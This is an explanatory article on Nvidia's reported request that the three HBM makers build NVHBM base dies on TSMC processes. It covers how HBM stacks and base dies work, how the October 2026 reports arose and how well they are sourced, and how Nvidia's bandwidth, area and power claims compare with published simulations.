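# Nvidia's request that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron build NVHBM base dies on TSMC processes

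## High-bandwidth memory and its base die

Nvidia, the American designer of AI processors, has reportedly asked the memory makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to have the base die of its new custom memory, NVHBM, made on a process from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. All data moving between the memory and the processor pass through the base die. The Seoul Economic Daily reported the request in October 2026, citing industry sources, and English-language coverage includes Asharq Al-Awsat's *Samsung to Use TSMC Technology for Nvidia's Next-generation Memory Chips* (2026). Memory makers have so far designed the base die themselves, and Samsung owns a contract chipmaking business that competes with TSMC, so the request could affect who controls a part that most large AI processors need.

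### The parts of a stack

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM whose chips are stacked vertically and placed beside the processor inside the same package. DRAM is the working memory of almost every computer, and it holds each bit as a small electric charge. In a desktop computer, the DRAM chips lie flat on a circuit board, a few centimetres from the processor.

The DRAM chips in the stack are called core dies (a die is a single bare piece of silicon). The base die, also called the logic die, sits beneath them. Through-silicon vias (TSVs), conductors that run vertically through each chip, connect the layers. A die can have thousands of them, according to SK Hynix (2024).

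*DL-PIM* (2025) describes three main areas of the base die in a conventional stack: a central field of TSVs that carry signals and power up to the core dies, a block of test circuitry, and a PHY, the physical-layer circuit that sends and receives electrical signals at the edge of a chip. The base die does not hold the processor's data. Wang Yuqi, an analyst at the market research firm TrendForce, told 郑 (2026), in *英伟达要生产定制化NVHBM*, that the base die is the only signal path between the core dies and the AI chip, and that its stability directly affects the whole stack's performance.

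The stack and the processor sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring that connects them. The processor has a PHY at its end of the wires that matches the one in the stack. A processor usually has several stacks around it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists eight stacks for Nvidia's Rubin R100, with up to sixteen dies in each.

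### A read request, from the processor to the DRAM and back

In current systems the memory controller, the circuit that schedules all use of the DRAM, sits on the processor. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026) divides the controller into five parts: a front end, queues and buffers, a scheduler, a maintenance engine and error-correction logic.

When the processor needs data at some address, the front end translates the address into a channel, one half of that channel, a bank (a grid of memory cells), a row and a column. HBM4, the sixth generation of HBM, has 32 channels that work independently. The request then waits in a queue while the scheduler, which tracks the state of every bank, works out which command can go next without breaking the DRAM's timing rules.

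Several commands may be necessary because a bank cannot deliver a single item directly. *RoMe* (Nam, Baek and colleagues, 2025) explains that the bank must first close any other row it has open and then open the right one, which copies the entire row, several kilobytes long, into a buffer. A read command can then select the piece the processor requested, which is 32 bytes in HBM4. Because opening a row is slower than reading from an open one, a good scheduler groups requests for the same row and keeps other banks busy while one is opening a row.

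Each command leaves through the processor's PHY, crosses the interposer, enters the base die through its own PHY and travels up the TSVs to the right core die. To return data, the bank puts 256 bits on its internal bus. They pass through a buffer shared by neighbouring banks, then go back by the same route, down the TSVs to the base die and across the interposer to the processor, where the controller checks them for errors.

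The controller also has to preserve the data stored in the DRAM. It must order regular refreshes because the cells leak charge, and it must guard against RowHammer, a fault in which repeatedly opening one row corrupts neighbouring rows. Taller stacks have more banks to maintain. In Yogananda and Li's simulations, this maintenance took 0.4% of the available command slots with four core dies and 1.63% with sixteen.

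In conventional HBM, the base die acts as a relay, and the processor's side of the interposer sets the timing and order of every command. NVHBM differs because NVIDIA puts its own memory controller in the base die.

### Why memory bandwidth limits AI processors

Bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver each second, matters so much to AI because of how large language models produce text. Ma and Patterson of Google divide the work into two phases. During prefill, the processor takes in all of the user's text at once. It can read each of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) once and use it for many words, so the limit is often the speed of arithmetic. During decode, the model generates its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For every token, the processor has to read the weights again, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results from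 the text so far. It does little arithmetic on each number it reads, so it spends much of its time waiting for memory.

Hardware trends have made the wait longer. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the speed of Nvidia's processors at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. (AI work mostly uses shorter numbers than 64 bits, so the comparison is a rough guide to the gap that a language model meets.)

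The peak bandwidth of a stack follows from two numbers:

bandwidth in gigabytes per second = number of data lines × gigabits per second on each line ÷ 8

Standard HBM4 has 2,048 data lines, each running at up to 8 gigabits per second. Together they carry up to 2,048 gigabytes, or about 2 terabytes, per second, because a byte is eight bits.

Designers can raise bandwidth by adding lines or making each line faster. From the first HBM in 2013 to HBM3E, the fifth generation, the number of lines stayed at 1,024 and only the speed rose. HBM4 doubled the number of lines. Makers also run their memory faster than the standard rate. Samsung (2026) lists a consistent speed of 11.7 gigabits per second for its HBM4 and a maximum of 13. AMD, which is working with Samsung on memory for its AI processors, lists the same product's top bandwidth as 3.3 terabytes per second.

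| Memory | Data lines | Gigabits per second per line | Gigabytes per second per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM (2013) | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 |
| HBM4, standard rate | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 |
| HBM4, Samsung, consistent speed | 2,048 | 11.7 | 2,995 |
| HBM4, Samsung, maximum | 2,048 | 13.0 | 3,328 |

A processor with eight standard HBM4 stacks can read about 16 terabytes per second at peak. If a model needs 160 gigabytes of weights for each token, reading them takes about a hundredth of a second, so a single user can get at most about 100 tokens per second, however fast the processor does the arithmetic. Operators increase total output by batching, so that one pass through the weights yields a token for each of many users, but the processor must still read each user's KV cache separately. Real systems also read more slowly than the peak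 rate because opening rows and refreshing cells take time.

### What the JEDEC standard fixes

Three companies can sell HBM for the same processor because they build to one specification. JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards association, published the HBM4 version in April 2025. Barry Wagner, a director of technical marketing at Nvidia, chaired the subcommittee responsible. The standard sets the 2,048-bit width, the rate of up to 8 gigabits per second, the 32 channels and a few permitted voltages. It allows stacks of four, eight, twelve or sixteen core dies, with up to 64 gigabytes per stack. It also sets rules for the controller, such as how long it may delay a refresh. JEDEC defined the new interface so that a single controller can work with both HBM3 and HBM4.

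The specification divides the work between two companies. The memory maker supplies the core dies and the base die, as described in Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026). The processor designer supplies the controller and its PHY. Neither company needs to know the internal design of the other's chip. Customers still test each supplier's product before buying in quantity, a step known as qualification. Wang told 郑 that every supplier's HBM has to pass checks of its performance with the AI chip and its behaviour in TSMC's packaging.

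Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, argues that the drawback of this interchangeability is a very wide interface in which each line is very slow, though the total bandwidth is large. In addition to the 2,048 data lines, Nam and colleagues count 18 command pins for each of the 32 channels, or 576 more. All these connections have to leave the processor along its edge, where space is short. Yogananda and Li estimate that the PHY for one HBM4 stack measures 8 by 2.5 millimetres and so takes up 20 square millimetres of the processor, though they also cite a figure of 15 square millimetres.

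A different base die can give the same DRAM a different external interface. JEDEC's SPHBM4 standard, designed for cheaper packages without a silicon interposer, puts unchanged HBM4 core dies on a new base die. That die has 512 data lines instead of 2,048 and carries four times as much data on each, or 32 gigabits per second at the standard rate, so the total bandwidth is the same.

### From DRAM processes to logic processes

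A process is a generation of manufacturing technology, with its own transistors, wiring and design rules. DRAM and logic processes have diverged because DRAM processes are designed to pack in as many storage cells as possible at low cost, while logic processes are designed to produce fast, efficient transistors for computing. Up to HBM3E, the memory makers designed their own base dies and made them on their own DRAM lines, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants Diverge on HBM Base Die* (2025), which summarises reporting by the South Korean outlet Digital Daily. With HBM4, they began to move the base die to logic processes.

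The reasons are speed, power and heat. DRAM production lines use planar transistors, which lie flat on the silicon. Modern logic production lines use FinFETs, whose raised, fin-shaped channel gives better control of the current. According to TrendForce's summary, planar transistors are slower, less power-efficient and worse for signal integrity (how cleanly a signal arrives at the far end of a wire). Ma and Patterson also say that logic built in a DRAM process is slower and uses more power. These weaknesses mattered less when the base die had half as many wires to drive.

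Heat is a particular problem for a base die because DRAM is stacked on top of it. In Yogananda and Li's model of a sixteen-die stack, each additional watt in the base die warms the hottest core die by about 2.3 °C. Above 85 °C, DRAM needs refreshing twice as often, which leaves less time for reads and writes, and the model's operating limit is 95 °C. Yogananda and Li assume a baseline of 85 °C for a busy stack of that height, so saving even a watt or two in the base die helps.

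A logic process also fits more circuitry into the same area. In April 2024, SK Hynix said it would use TSMC for its HBM4 base die to make room for additional functions and to customise HBM for particular customers. TSMC offered two processes for such dies that year. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Unveils Next-Generation HBM4 Base Dies* (2024) describes the 12-nanometre process as the economical choice and the 5-nanometre process as having more logic and lower power. (The numbers name process generations and need not match the length of any part of the chip. A smaller number means a newer, denser process.) *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) lists functions that the extra room makes possible, including computing close to the memory and moving the memory controller out of the processor.

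The HBM4 standard did not require the change. According to TrendForce's summary, Micron planned to keep a DRAM process for its HBM4 base die because of cost, and to switch only with HBM4E, the seventh generation.

### Designing, manufacturing and packaging a chip

Three kinds of work go into a finished chip, and different companies often do them.

Designing a chip means producing a complete plan of its circuits and the shapes that will form them on the silicon. Nvidia designs its processors but does not own the factories that make them.

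To make a chip from the design, a factory builds the transistors on a silicon wafer and adds the layers of metal that wire them together. For a base die, it also forms the TSVs. A company that manufactures chips designed by other firms is called a foundry. TSMC is a foundry, and Samsung has a foundry division alongside its memory business.

Packaging comes near the end of chip production. It protects finished chips and connects them to one another, as KED Global's *Samsung Elec to provide HBM3, packaging service to Nvidia* explains. HBM is assembled in two steps. First, the memory maker stacks the core dies on the base die. Then another company mounts the finished stacks beside the processor. For many AI processors, that company is TSMC, which uses a technology called CoWoS.

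SK Hynix designs the base die for its HBM4. According to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Holding the Fate of Samsung and SK HBM Simultaneously*, TSMC builds the die's transistors, TSVs and wiring. SK Hynix then tests the wafers, assembles the stacks with its own core dies and tests them again. The stacks go back to TSMC, which mounts them next to the processor. For HBM3E, SK Hynix made the base die itself and TSMC only mounted the stacks.

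For a memory maker, "working with TSMC" can refer to packaging, which TSMC was already doing for HBM before HBM4, or to manufacturing the base die, which Nvidia has reportedly requested. Neither role includes designing the base die, which the memory maker does in standard HBM and Nvidia does in NVHBM.

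## What was reported in October 2026 and what is confirmed

On 18 October 2026, the Seoul Economic Daily, a South Korean business newspaper, reported that Samsung would make base dies for NVHBM on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Reuters summarised the story in English the same day, and Business Standard ran the summary as *Samsung to tap TSMC technology for Nvidia's custom memory chips* (2026). The story named TSMC as the foundry and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as the memory makers. Nvidia had not named these companies when it announced NVHBM in August.

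### The newspaper's claims

The newspaper's central claim, attributed to industry sources, is that Nvidia asked all three memory makers to use a TSMC process for the NVHBM base die. The Reuters report in Business Standard contains no response from Nvidia, TSMC or any of the memory makers.

That text links the 3-nanometre process to Samsung's base dies, but refers only to "TSMC's process" when describing the request to all three companies. 郑, writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and 黃 (2026), in *輝達一聲令下！三星破天荒首度當台積電客戶 3奈米製程成關鍵*, wrote that Nvidia wants every supplier to use the 3-nanometre process. The difference matters because TSMC has more than one process suitable for base dies, so the three makers could all use TSMC without using the same process.

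Nvidia reportedly wants the core dies made with sixth-generation 10-nanometre-class DRAM technology, which 張 (2026), in *破天荒！韓媒：三星應輝達要求 下一代HBM基礎晶粒採用台積電3奈米製程*, identifies as the 1c process. HBM generations are counted separately, and NVHBM reportedly builds on the seventh, HBM4E. The request is looser for core dies than for base dies, because each memory maker would use its own version of 1c in its own factories, while TSMC would make all the base dies. Micron calls its version 1-gamma, and TrendForce already expected Micron to adopt it for HBM4E.

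Samsung accepted Nvidia's requirements after an internal review, according to the newspaper, which described this as the first time Samsung has worked with TSMC at the manufacturing stage of HBM. The reported agreement does not cover standard HBM or custom HBM for other customers, which Samsung plans to keep making in-house. For HBM4, Samsung's own foundry makes the base die on a 4-nanometre process.

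The newspaper, citing an unnamed source, reported that Samsung is also assessing whether its foundry could make NVHBM base dies if demand exceeds TSMC's capacity. 黃 adds that Samsung would use its 2-nanometre process, while 張 writes more broadly that Samsung has not ruled out using its own foundry during NVHBM's development and production. Samsung's assessment does not yet make it a second source, because Nvidia would have to approve the resulting part.

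According to 張, the newspaper reported that Nvidia made the request because the suppliers make base dies in different ways, which would make it hard to get consistent performance from them even with one design. A common process would also reduce the work of qualifying each supplier's product separately.

### The sequence of events

Samsung was open to having another company make its base dies well before Nvidia announced NVHBM. On an earnings call on 31 October 2024, vice president Kim Jae-jun said Samsung would consider both its own factories and external ones, TrendForce reported.

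In August 2025, two newspapers reported that Nvidia planned a base die of its own. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Eyes Small-Scale HBM Base Die Production in 2027* (2025), published on 18 August, cited a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times of a 3-nanometre die scheduled for small-batch trial production in the second half of 2027. Eight days later, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans 2027 HBM Logic Die Design* (2025) cited the South Korean outlet Hankyung, whose sources expected Nvidia to take on the design from the second half of 2027. These dates are hard to reconcile if Hankyung meant the start of design work, since a chip's design must be finished before trial production.

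Hankyung also reported that Nvidia planned to diversify its supply of the dies. That fits poorly with a request that all three memory makers use TSMC, although Hankyung's sources thought Nvidia might still need TSMC to manufacture the dies. TrendForce added its own forecast to both articles. It expected Nvidia to buy standard HBM4E from SK Hynix in the first half of 2027, with a base die on TSMC's 12-nanometre process, and then to move to customised HBM4E on TSMC's 3-nanometre process from the second half of 2027 through 2028. TrendForce did not mention Samsung or Micron as suppliers in the forecast.

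By March 2026, SK Hynix was reportedly considering TSMC's 3-nanometre process for its HBM4E base dies, and observers expected it to use 1c DRAM for the core dies, according to a Chosun Daily report cited by TrendForce. The October story describes the same combination. Samsung was reportedly set to stay with its own 4-nanometre process for HBM4E, so Nvidia's request would have required a much larger change from Samsung than from SK Hynix.

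Samsung's foundry was also earning money from base dies by then. According to TrendForce, Samsung said in its 30 July 2026 earnings release that rising HBM4 shipments and stronger demand for base dies from customers in the Americas had helped improve the foundry's revenue.

Nvidia announced NVHBM on 26 August 2026 as an addition to NVLink Fusion, its programme for connecting other companies' processors to its interconnect and racks. It named Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, as the first company to work on the memory. According to Counterpoint Research, the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek adopted NVLink Fusion five days later and said it would offer the programme to its own customers.

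In the first Korean coverage, on 2 September, *엔비디아가 바꾼 HBM 룰…삼성 '수직통합'·SK '개방연합' 격돌* (서, 2026) contrasted Samsung's vertical integration with SK Hynix's open alliance. That contrast looked less clear by 16 September, when *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies* (Hsiao, 2026), in the Taiwanese trade publication DigiTimes, described reports that Samsung was pairing its own foundry with TSMC. Hsiao also noted that SK Hynix was reportedly weighing Intel alongside TSMC, and that Micron had confirmed TSMC as the manufacturer of its next-generation base die.

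The trade press had already reported Samsung's use of TSMC a month before the Seoul Economic Daily's October story, which tied it to a request from Nvidia to all three memory makers. The reports about Intel suggest a move towards more foundries rather than one, but both accounts could be right if SK Hynix were considering Intel for HBM that it sells to customers other than Nvidia.

郑 asked Samsung about the October story the next day. Samsung replied that it does not comment on matters involving customers.

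### Company statements, unnamed sources and inference

Several outlets carried the story within a day, but most were retelling the Seoul Economic Daily's reporting, so they add little evidence. The closest thing to independent support comes from an unnamed person in the memory industry, who told 郑 that Nvidia had made the request in the context of custom HBM. That person may have known of the request directly or may have been commenting on the news.

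| Claim | Basis | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NVHBM puts Nvidia's memory controller in the base die | Nvidia's August announcement | Company statement |
| Several memory makers will offer one standard implementation | Nvidia's August announcement | Company statement |
| TSMC will make Micron's next-generation base die | Micron's confirmation, relayed by Hsiao | Company statement, second-hand |
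| Nvidia asked all three makers to use a TSMC process and 1c DRAM | Seoul Economic Daily | Unnamed industry sources |
| Samsung accepted after an internal review | Seoul Economic Daily | Newspaper report; Samsung declined to comment |
| Samsung is assessing its own foundry as a fallback | Seoul Economic Daily | One unnamed source |
| Samsung and TSMC will develop the base die jointly | Eastmoney's *应英伟达标准化要求 三星将与台积电首次合作生产HBM！* (2026) | Inference from the October story |
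| Amazon's Trainium4 will be the first chip to use NVHBM | Counterpoint Research | Inference from Nvidia's announcement |

Nvidia's statements are consistent with the October report but do not confirm it. In its announcement, Nvidia promises a standard implementation from "multiple memory providers", which should reduce the work of integrating and qualifying each supplier's memory. In a technical post, it describes the base die as "designed and validated with leading memory vendors". Neither text names a memory maker, a foundry or a process. A company that wants identical parts from three suppliers has an obvious reason to prefer one foundry, but it could also try to qualify the same design at two.

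Micron's confirmation is firmer evidence about TSMC's role, though it concerns Micron's next-generation base die in general. TrendForce expected TSMC to make Micron's base dies for both standard and custom HBM4E. Micron could therefore be using TSMC for reasons unrelated to Nvidia's request.

The claim that Samsung and TSMC would jointly develop the base die comes from the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe, whose article Eastmoney republished. Cailianshe presented it as a consequence of the reported deal, but Reuters' summary contains no similar claim. It also conflicts with Counterpoint Research's description, in which Nvidia designs the controller, the interface and the link protocol, and the memory makers build to that design. Samsung and TSMC engineers would still have to work together to some extent, because Samsung must stack its core dies on the chip TSMC produces, but that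 would not make them joint designers of the chip.

The claim that Trainium4, Amazon's next AI accelerator, will contain NVHBM has become more definite in retelling than Nvidia's announcement supports. The announcement says that Annapurna Labs will support NVLink Fusion starting with Trainium4 and will work with Nvidia on NVHBM, but it does not say that Trainium4 will contain the memory. TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* notes that the one named customer has not specified which chip will use it.

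### Terms that are not public

Nvidia's two August texts and Reuters' summary of the October story give no order volumes, and 黃 describes the size of the orders as unconfirmed. NVLink Fusion customers such as Amazon are one source of demand, but Nvidia also says that NVHBM uses the same technology as its own future GPUs, the processors that make up most of its AI business. If those GPUs use the same base die, TSMC would have to make far more base dies than the outside customers alone would need.

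The published accounts also give no prices. A finished stack would combine a memory maker's core dies and assembly with TSMC's manufacturing and Nvidia's design, but the accounts do not specify how the three would share the revenue or whether Nvidia would charge separately for the controller design when another company buys the memory.

The start of production is unconfirmed, according to 黃. The most specific date in the earlier coverage is the second half of 2027, which Commercial Times reported for trial production, but this was a rumour from a year before the announcement. When covering the announcement, TechRadar noted that standard HBM4E was still at the sampling stage, with a launch expected in 2027. Late 2027 is therefore plausible for early NVHBM, but none of the companies has publicly committed to it.

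It is also unclear who would order the wafers from TSMC. Samsung could order them and sell Nvidia a complete stack, or Nvidia could buy the base dies and supply them to the memory makers for assembly. 黃's headline calls Samsung a first-time TSMC customer, which assumes that Samsung would place the order, but the article gives no contract terms. Business Standard's wording, that Samsung will "use" TSMC's process, fits either arrangement. The choice would affect whose allocation of TSMC's capacity the dies take up, who profits from reselling them, and who bears the cost when a good base die ends up in a faulty stack.

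The accounts don't make clear whether memory makers must use TSMC to supply NVHBM. Reuters' summary says Nvidia "asked" them to use TSMC's process, but also that Samsung accepted Nvidia's "requirements". The Chinese-language accounts use 要求, which can mean either a request or a demand. If using TSMC is a condition, a maker that refused would lose its NVHBM orders, though it might still sell Nvidia standard HBM. If Nvidia only prefers TSMC, Samsung could try to persuade it to accept base dies from Samsung's own foundry, even before TSMC runs short.

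## How NVHBM works and what its performance figures rest on

Nvidia outlined the design of NVHBM and gave figures for its benefits in its two August 2026 texts. Other companies and researchers have described memory built the same way in more detail, and their figures provide a check on some of Nvidia's.

### A link that carries requests instead of DRAM commands

In conventional HBM, the processor's commands to the DRAM cross the JEDEC bus and must arrive at exact times. With Nvidia's controller in the base die, those timing rules apply only inside the stack, so Nvidia can replace the memory bus across the interposer with another kind of connection. Counterpoint Research describes the replacement as a narrower serialised link, which sends more bits one after another over fewer wires and which Nvidia can design for speed rather than interoperability.

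With a complete controller in the base die, the processor requests data by sending a short message with the address to read. The controller turns the message into DRAM commands, and the base die sends the data back across the link. For a write, the processor sends the data with the request and gets an acknowledgement. The controller also issues refresh commands, which stay within the stack.

Yogananda and Li simulated this arrangement for HBM4. Their die-to-die link replaces each channel's 64 data lines with 16 in each direction. Each new line runs four times as fast, at 32 gigabits per second, so the link can carry the channel's full 512 gigabits per second both ways. A whole stack needs 1,024 data lines instead of 2,048. In the simulations, moving the scheduler across this link changed bandwidth by at most about half a per cent.

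The link adds traffic and delay. Traffic increases because each message needs a label. To read 32 bytes, the processor sends a 16-byte description of the request, and each direction adds an 8-byte header, so 64 bytes cross the link for every 32 bytes of useful data. If a signal takes 10 nanoseconds to cross the link, a read on an idle system takes 20 to 23 nanoseconds longer. This delay matters little when a processor is streaming a model's weights, because it has many requests in progress at once. But with a 40-nanosecond crossing, streaming bandwidth fell to between 84% and 93% of the conventional system's, because the simulated controller could track only 128 requests per channel.

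Nvidia has not published the width, speed, protocol or delay of its own link. It also does not specify in its texts whether any controller functions, such as error correction, stay on the processor.

The layout has precedents. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils NVHBM Memory To Turbocharge AI Chip Speeds By 30%* compares it with AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX graphics card, which moved the memory controllers off the main die onto separate ones. AMD left the memory in separate packages, whereas NVHBM stacks it on top of the controller. Marvell, an American chip designer, announced custom HBM with a die-to-die link in December 2024. *StreamDQ* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at SK Hynix, assumes a similar structure, with the memory controllers in the base die behind a die-to-die PHY that faces the processor.

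### Space at the processor's edge

Patel, Xie and Bennett explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall* (2025) that HBM can occupy only two of a processor's four edges, because the other two carry connections that leave the package. The edge length each stack needs therefore limits how many stacks a processor can have.

In Yogananda and Li's model, the standard HBM4 interface takes up 8 millimetres of edge. The narrow link needs to carry 16.4 terabits per second in each direction, or 32.8 in total, and it can fit 10.5 terabits per second into each millimetre:

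32.8 ÷ 10.5 ≈ 3.1 millimetres

That is a saving of 61%, but it shrinks as the memory gets faster, because the narrow link has to grow while the wide interface can stay the same size. At 13 gigabits per second per line, Yogananda and Li put the saving at 37%. Nvidia compares NVHBM with HBM4E, which is about that fast, so 37% is the better guide unless Nvidia's link is denser than the one Yogananda and Li modelled.

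The link also frees area on the processor. For each stack, replacing the wide PHY saves 15.07 square millimetres, and moving the controller's logic and storage saves another 1.79. The PHY therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the total, which fits Nvidia's statement that the area savings come mainly from a redesigned PHY. Moving the controller helps mainly by making the smaller PHY possible.

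Samsung's estimate of the controller's area is larger. At Hot Chips, an annual chip design conference, it said the controller takes up about 5% to 10% of a GPU's area and estimated that moving it off the GPU could raise performance by 10% to 20%, according to Financial News' *Samsung aims to give HBM a 'brain,' while SK builds ultra-high stacks* (2026). On an 800-square-millimetre GPU with eight stacks, even 5% would be 5 square millimetres per stack, nearly three times Yogananda and Li's figure. Samsung may be counting more circuitry as part of the controller.

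Fewer wires also make the interposer easier to lay out, though each wire has to carry a faster signal. According to Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4*, a narrower interface lets one processor connect to more stacks without a larger package. Using the freed edge this way leaves less room for the extra computing circuits that Nvidia emphasises.

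A controller in the base die could also serve several processor dies. In Yogananda and Li's simulation of two dies sharing a stack, a fixed half-and-half split wasted bandwidth whenever one die was busier than the other. When one die did all the work, a shared controller delivered 1.72 times the throughput of the fixed split. A shared controller on the processor side did almost as well, so the gain came from sharing. Putting the shared controller in the base die avoids duplicating the controller and PHY on each processor die. Nvidia has not listed sharing among NVHBM's features.

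### Heat beneath the DRAM

The circuits that leave the processor take up space on the base die. In Yogananda and Li's design, the link and the complete controller add 7.06 square millimetres, before subtracting the wide PHY that the die no longer needs. The die should have room for them. At Hot Chips, Samsung explained that the core dies largely determine the stack's footprint and that most of a standard base die is passive wiring, according to ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). But not all of that space is usable. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) reserves area for the memory's own support circuits and for empty margins at the edge of the die, and the TSVs that carry power restrict where large blocks can go.

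Heat is a harder constraint. In a stack, it spreads more easily within a layer than between layers. *On the Thermal Vulnerability of 3D-Stacked High-Bandwidth Memory Architectures* (2025) finds that the layers farthest from the heat sink, typically those next to the logic die, accumulate the most heat. A hotter base die would therefore warm the DRAM that already has the most difficulty losing heat.

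Whether NVHBM's base die runs hotter than a standard one depends mostly on its link. In Yogananda and Li's model, the controller and its storage draw only 0.49 watts. The link draws far more, and its power depends on how much energy it takes to send each bit, measured in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). For a busy sixteen-die stack that starts at 85 °C, the model gives these results:

| Energy per bit sent over the link | Change in base-die power | Hottest core die |
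|---|---|---|
| 0.6 picojoules | +1.94 W | 89.5 °C |
| 0.4 picojoules | 0 | 85.0 °C |
| 0.3 picojoules | −0.96 W | 82.8 °C |

The first row uses the measured energy of an existing link, and the last uses the energy target of UCIe, an open standard for connecting chips within a package. At that target, the stack drops below the temperature above which DRAM needs refreshing twice as often. The model assumes ordinary HBM4 at 8 gigabits per second per line. NVHBM is supposed to move much more data, which would magnify the change in temperature, whether up or down.

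A small, fast PHY concentrates its heat, so power density matters as well as total power. Samsung expects power density to rise from 0.5 watts per square millimetre in standard HBM4E to more than 2 in HBM5, ServeTheHome reports. It proposes a block that conducts heat away from the PHY and lowers the peak temperature by more than 35% if it covers over half of the PHY. Samsung considers the heat from a relocated controller manageable. It has an interest in that conclusion because it wants to sell such base dies, but Yogananda and Li's low figure for the controller supports it. SK Hynix's iHBM design adds a separate path for heat and cuts thermal resistance by more than 30%, according to Financial News.

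The adjacent processor also heats the memory. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) cites work in which GPU heat became the dominant thermal stress on the HBM. If designers fill the freed area with more computing circuits, those circuits may warm the DRAM more than the controller does.

Hot DRAM also draws more current. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports that the current drawn by ten HBM2 chips, an older generation, rose by an average of 5 to 9 milliamps per degree. At that rate, the 4.5-degree rise in the table's first row would add less than 50 milliamps, a minor increase. Reliability is a bigger concern. Patel and colleagues write that HBM failures are the leading cause of GPU failures in data from large cloud companies.

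Further functions in the base die would share the same thermal budget. Jeong and colleagues propose circuits that expand compressed model weights as they leave the DRAM, at 0.355 watts per circuit on a 12-nanometre process. They consider this practical, but their design places one circuit on each half-channel. HBM4 has 64 half-channels, so a full set running at that power would draw about 23 watts. That is more than ten times the power increase that warmed Yogananda and Li's stack by 4.5 degrees, so the circuits would need a more efficient process, lower activity or much better cooling.

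### Nvidia's claims and their wording

All of Nvidia's main comparisons are with standard HBM4E.

| Measure | Nvidia's figure | What Nvidia leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per stack | Up to 30% more | The speed of the standard stack |
| HBM power | 15% less, or "up to" 15% less | Whether both stacks move the same amount of data |
| PHY and support area | Up to 67% less | Which circuits count as support |
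| Area on the XPU's compute die | Up to 25% more, or up to 30% more | The size of the die and the number of stacks |
| "Usable silicon" across the layout | Up to 80% more | What counts as usable |
| Performance per XPU | 30% more | The workload and the rest of the system |

The technical post gives up to 25% more compute die area in one passage and up to 30% more "available main-die silicon for compute or other features" in another. Nvidia does not explain the difference, but the figures may be percentages of different areas, such as the whole die and the part not already taken by fixed functions. The announcement uses only the 25% figure.

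Nvidia also drops the words "up to" from the 30% for bandwidth and 25% for area when it calculates overall performance. It therefore uses best-case increases to produce what reads like a typical result.

Counterpoint Research concludes that the PHY saving is the only claim with a basis outsiders can check, which is the number of pins. It notes that HBM4E was not yet shipping and that Nvidia had disclosed no baseline for the bandwidth, area and performance claims. The pin count shows why the PHY should take up less area, but not how much less, because a faster pin may need a larger circuit.

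### Checking area, bandwidth and power

Yogananda and Li's link occupies 4.93 square millimetres of the processor. That is 75% less than their main estimate for the wide PHY, 20 square millimetres, and 67% less than their alternative estimate of 15. The 67% saving matches Nvidia's figure, but Yogananda and Li modelled HBM4, not HBM4E. Tom's Hardware reports that GUC, a Taiwanese chip-design company, puts the HBM4E PHY at 15 square millimetres, with lines running at 12 gigabits per second. Scaled up to that speed, the narrow link would occupy about 7.4 square millimetres, which would cut the saving to about 51%. To reach 67%, Nvidia would need a denser link, or one with less capacity for writes than for reads. Both are feasible, so Nvidia's claim is plausible, but it doesn't follow directly from the narrower interface.

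Nvidia's 25% figure for compute area is harder to match. With eight stacks, Yogananda and Li's savings come to between 95 and 135 square millimetres, depending on the size of the PHY being replaced. That is 11% to 16% of the largest chip that standard lithography can print in one exposure, which is about 858 square millimetres. The saving would reach 25% only if Nvidia were comparing it with a smaller area of roughly 380 to 540 square millimetres, which could be the part of the die devoted to computing. A smaller die with many stacks would also give a larger percentage.

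The bandwidth NVHBM would reach with a 30% gain depends heavily on the missing baseline. If the baseline is GUC's HBM4E, which carries about 3.1 terabytes per second, NVHBM would reach about 4.0. That would only equal the HBM4E that SK Hynix has previewed, which runs at up to 16 gigabits per second per line and reaches about 4 terabytes per second, according to Wccftech's *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (2026). With SK Hynix's part as the baseline, NVHBM would reach about 5.3 terabytes per second. Even Samsung's HBM4, from the previous generation, can run faster than GUC's HBM4E.

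Moving the controller does not by itself produce 30% more bandwidth. The TSVs between the base die and the core dies stay the same in all of Yogananda and Li's designs, so the stack can deliver no more data than before. Taking maintenance commands off the processor's command wires raised bandwidth by less than 0.2%. The extra bandwidth would have to come from faster core dies or TSVs, and the external link would have to keep up. A narrow link could help if the wide interface was holding back DRAM that could already run faster. Nvidia's reported demand for 1c DRAM would fit with faster core dies, but Nvidia has not explained where the gain comes from.

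The power claim can be compared with estimates of the energy needed to move a bit. *Advancing Energy Efficient AI*, a slide deck hosted by Stanford University, puts HBM at about 3.5 picojoules per bit. Fifteen per cent of that is 0.53 picojoules. In Yogananda and Li's model, the wide interface uses 0.9 picojoules per useful bit and the most efficient narrow link uses 0.38, a saving of 0.52. So a very good link could account for the whole 15%. At the UCIe target, the saving would be about 9%, and with the least efficient of their three links, power would go up. (The *Advancing Energy Efficient AI* figure is a rounded one from a comparison of ways to connect memory, and it may leave out some of the DRAM's own consumption, which would make the percentages smaller.)

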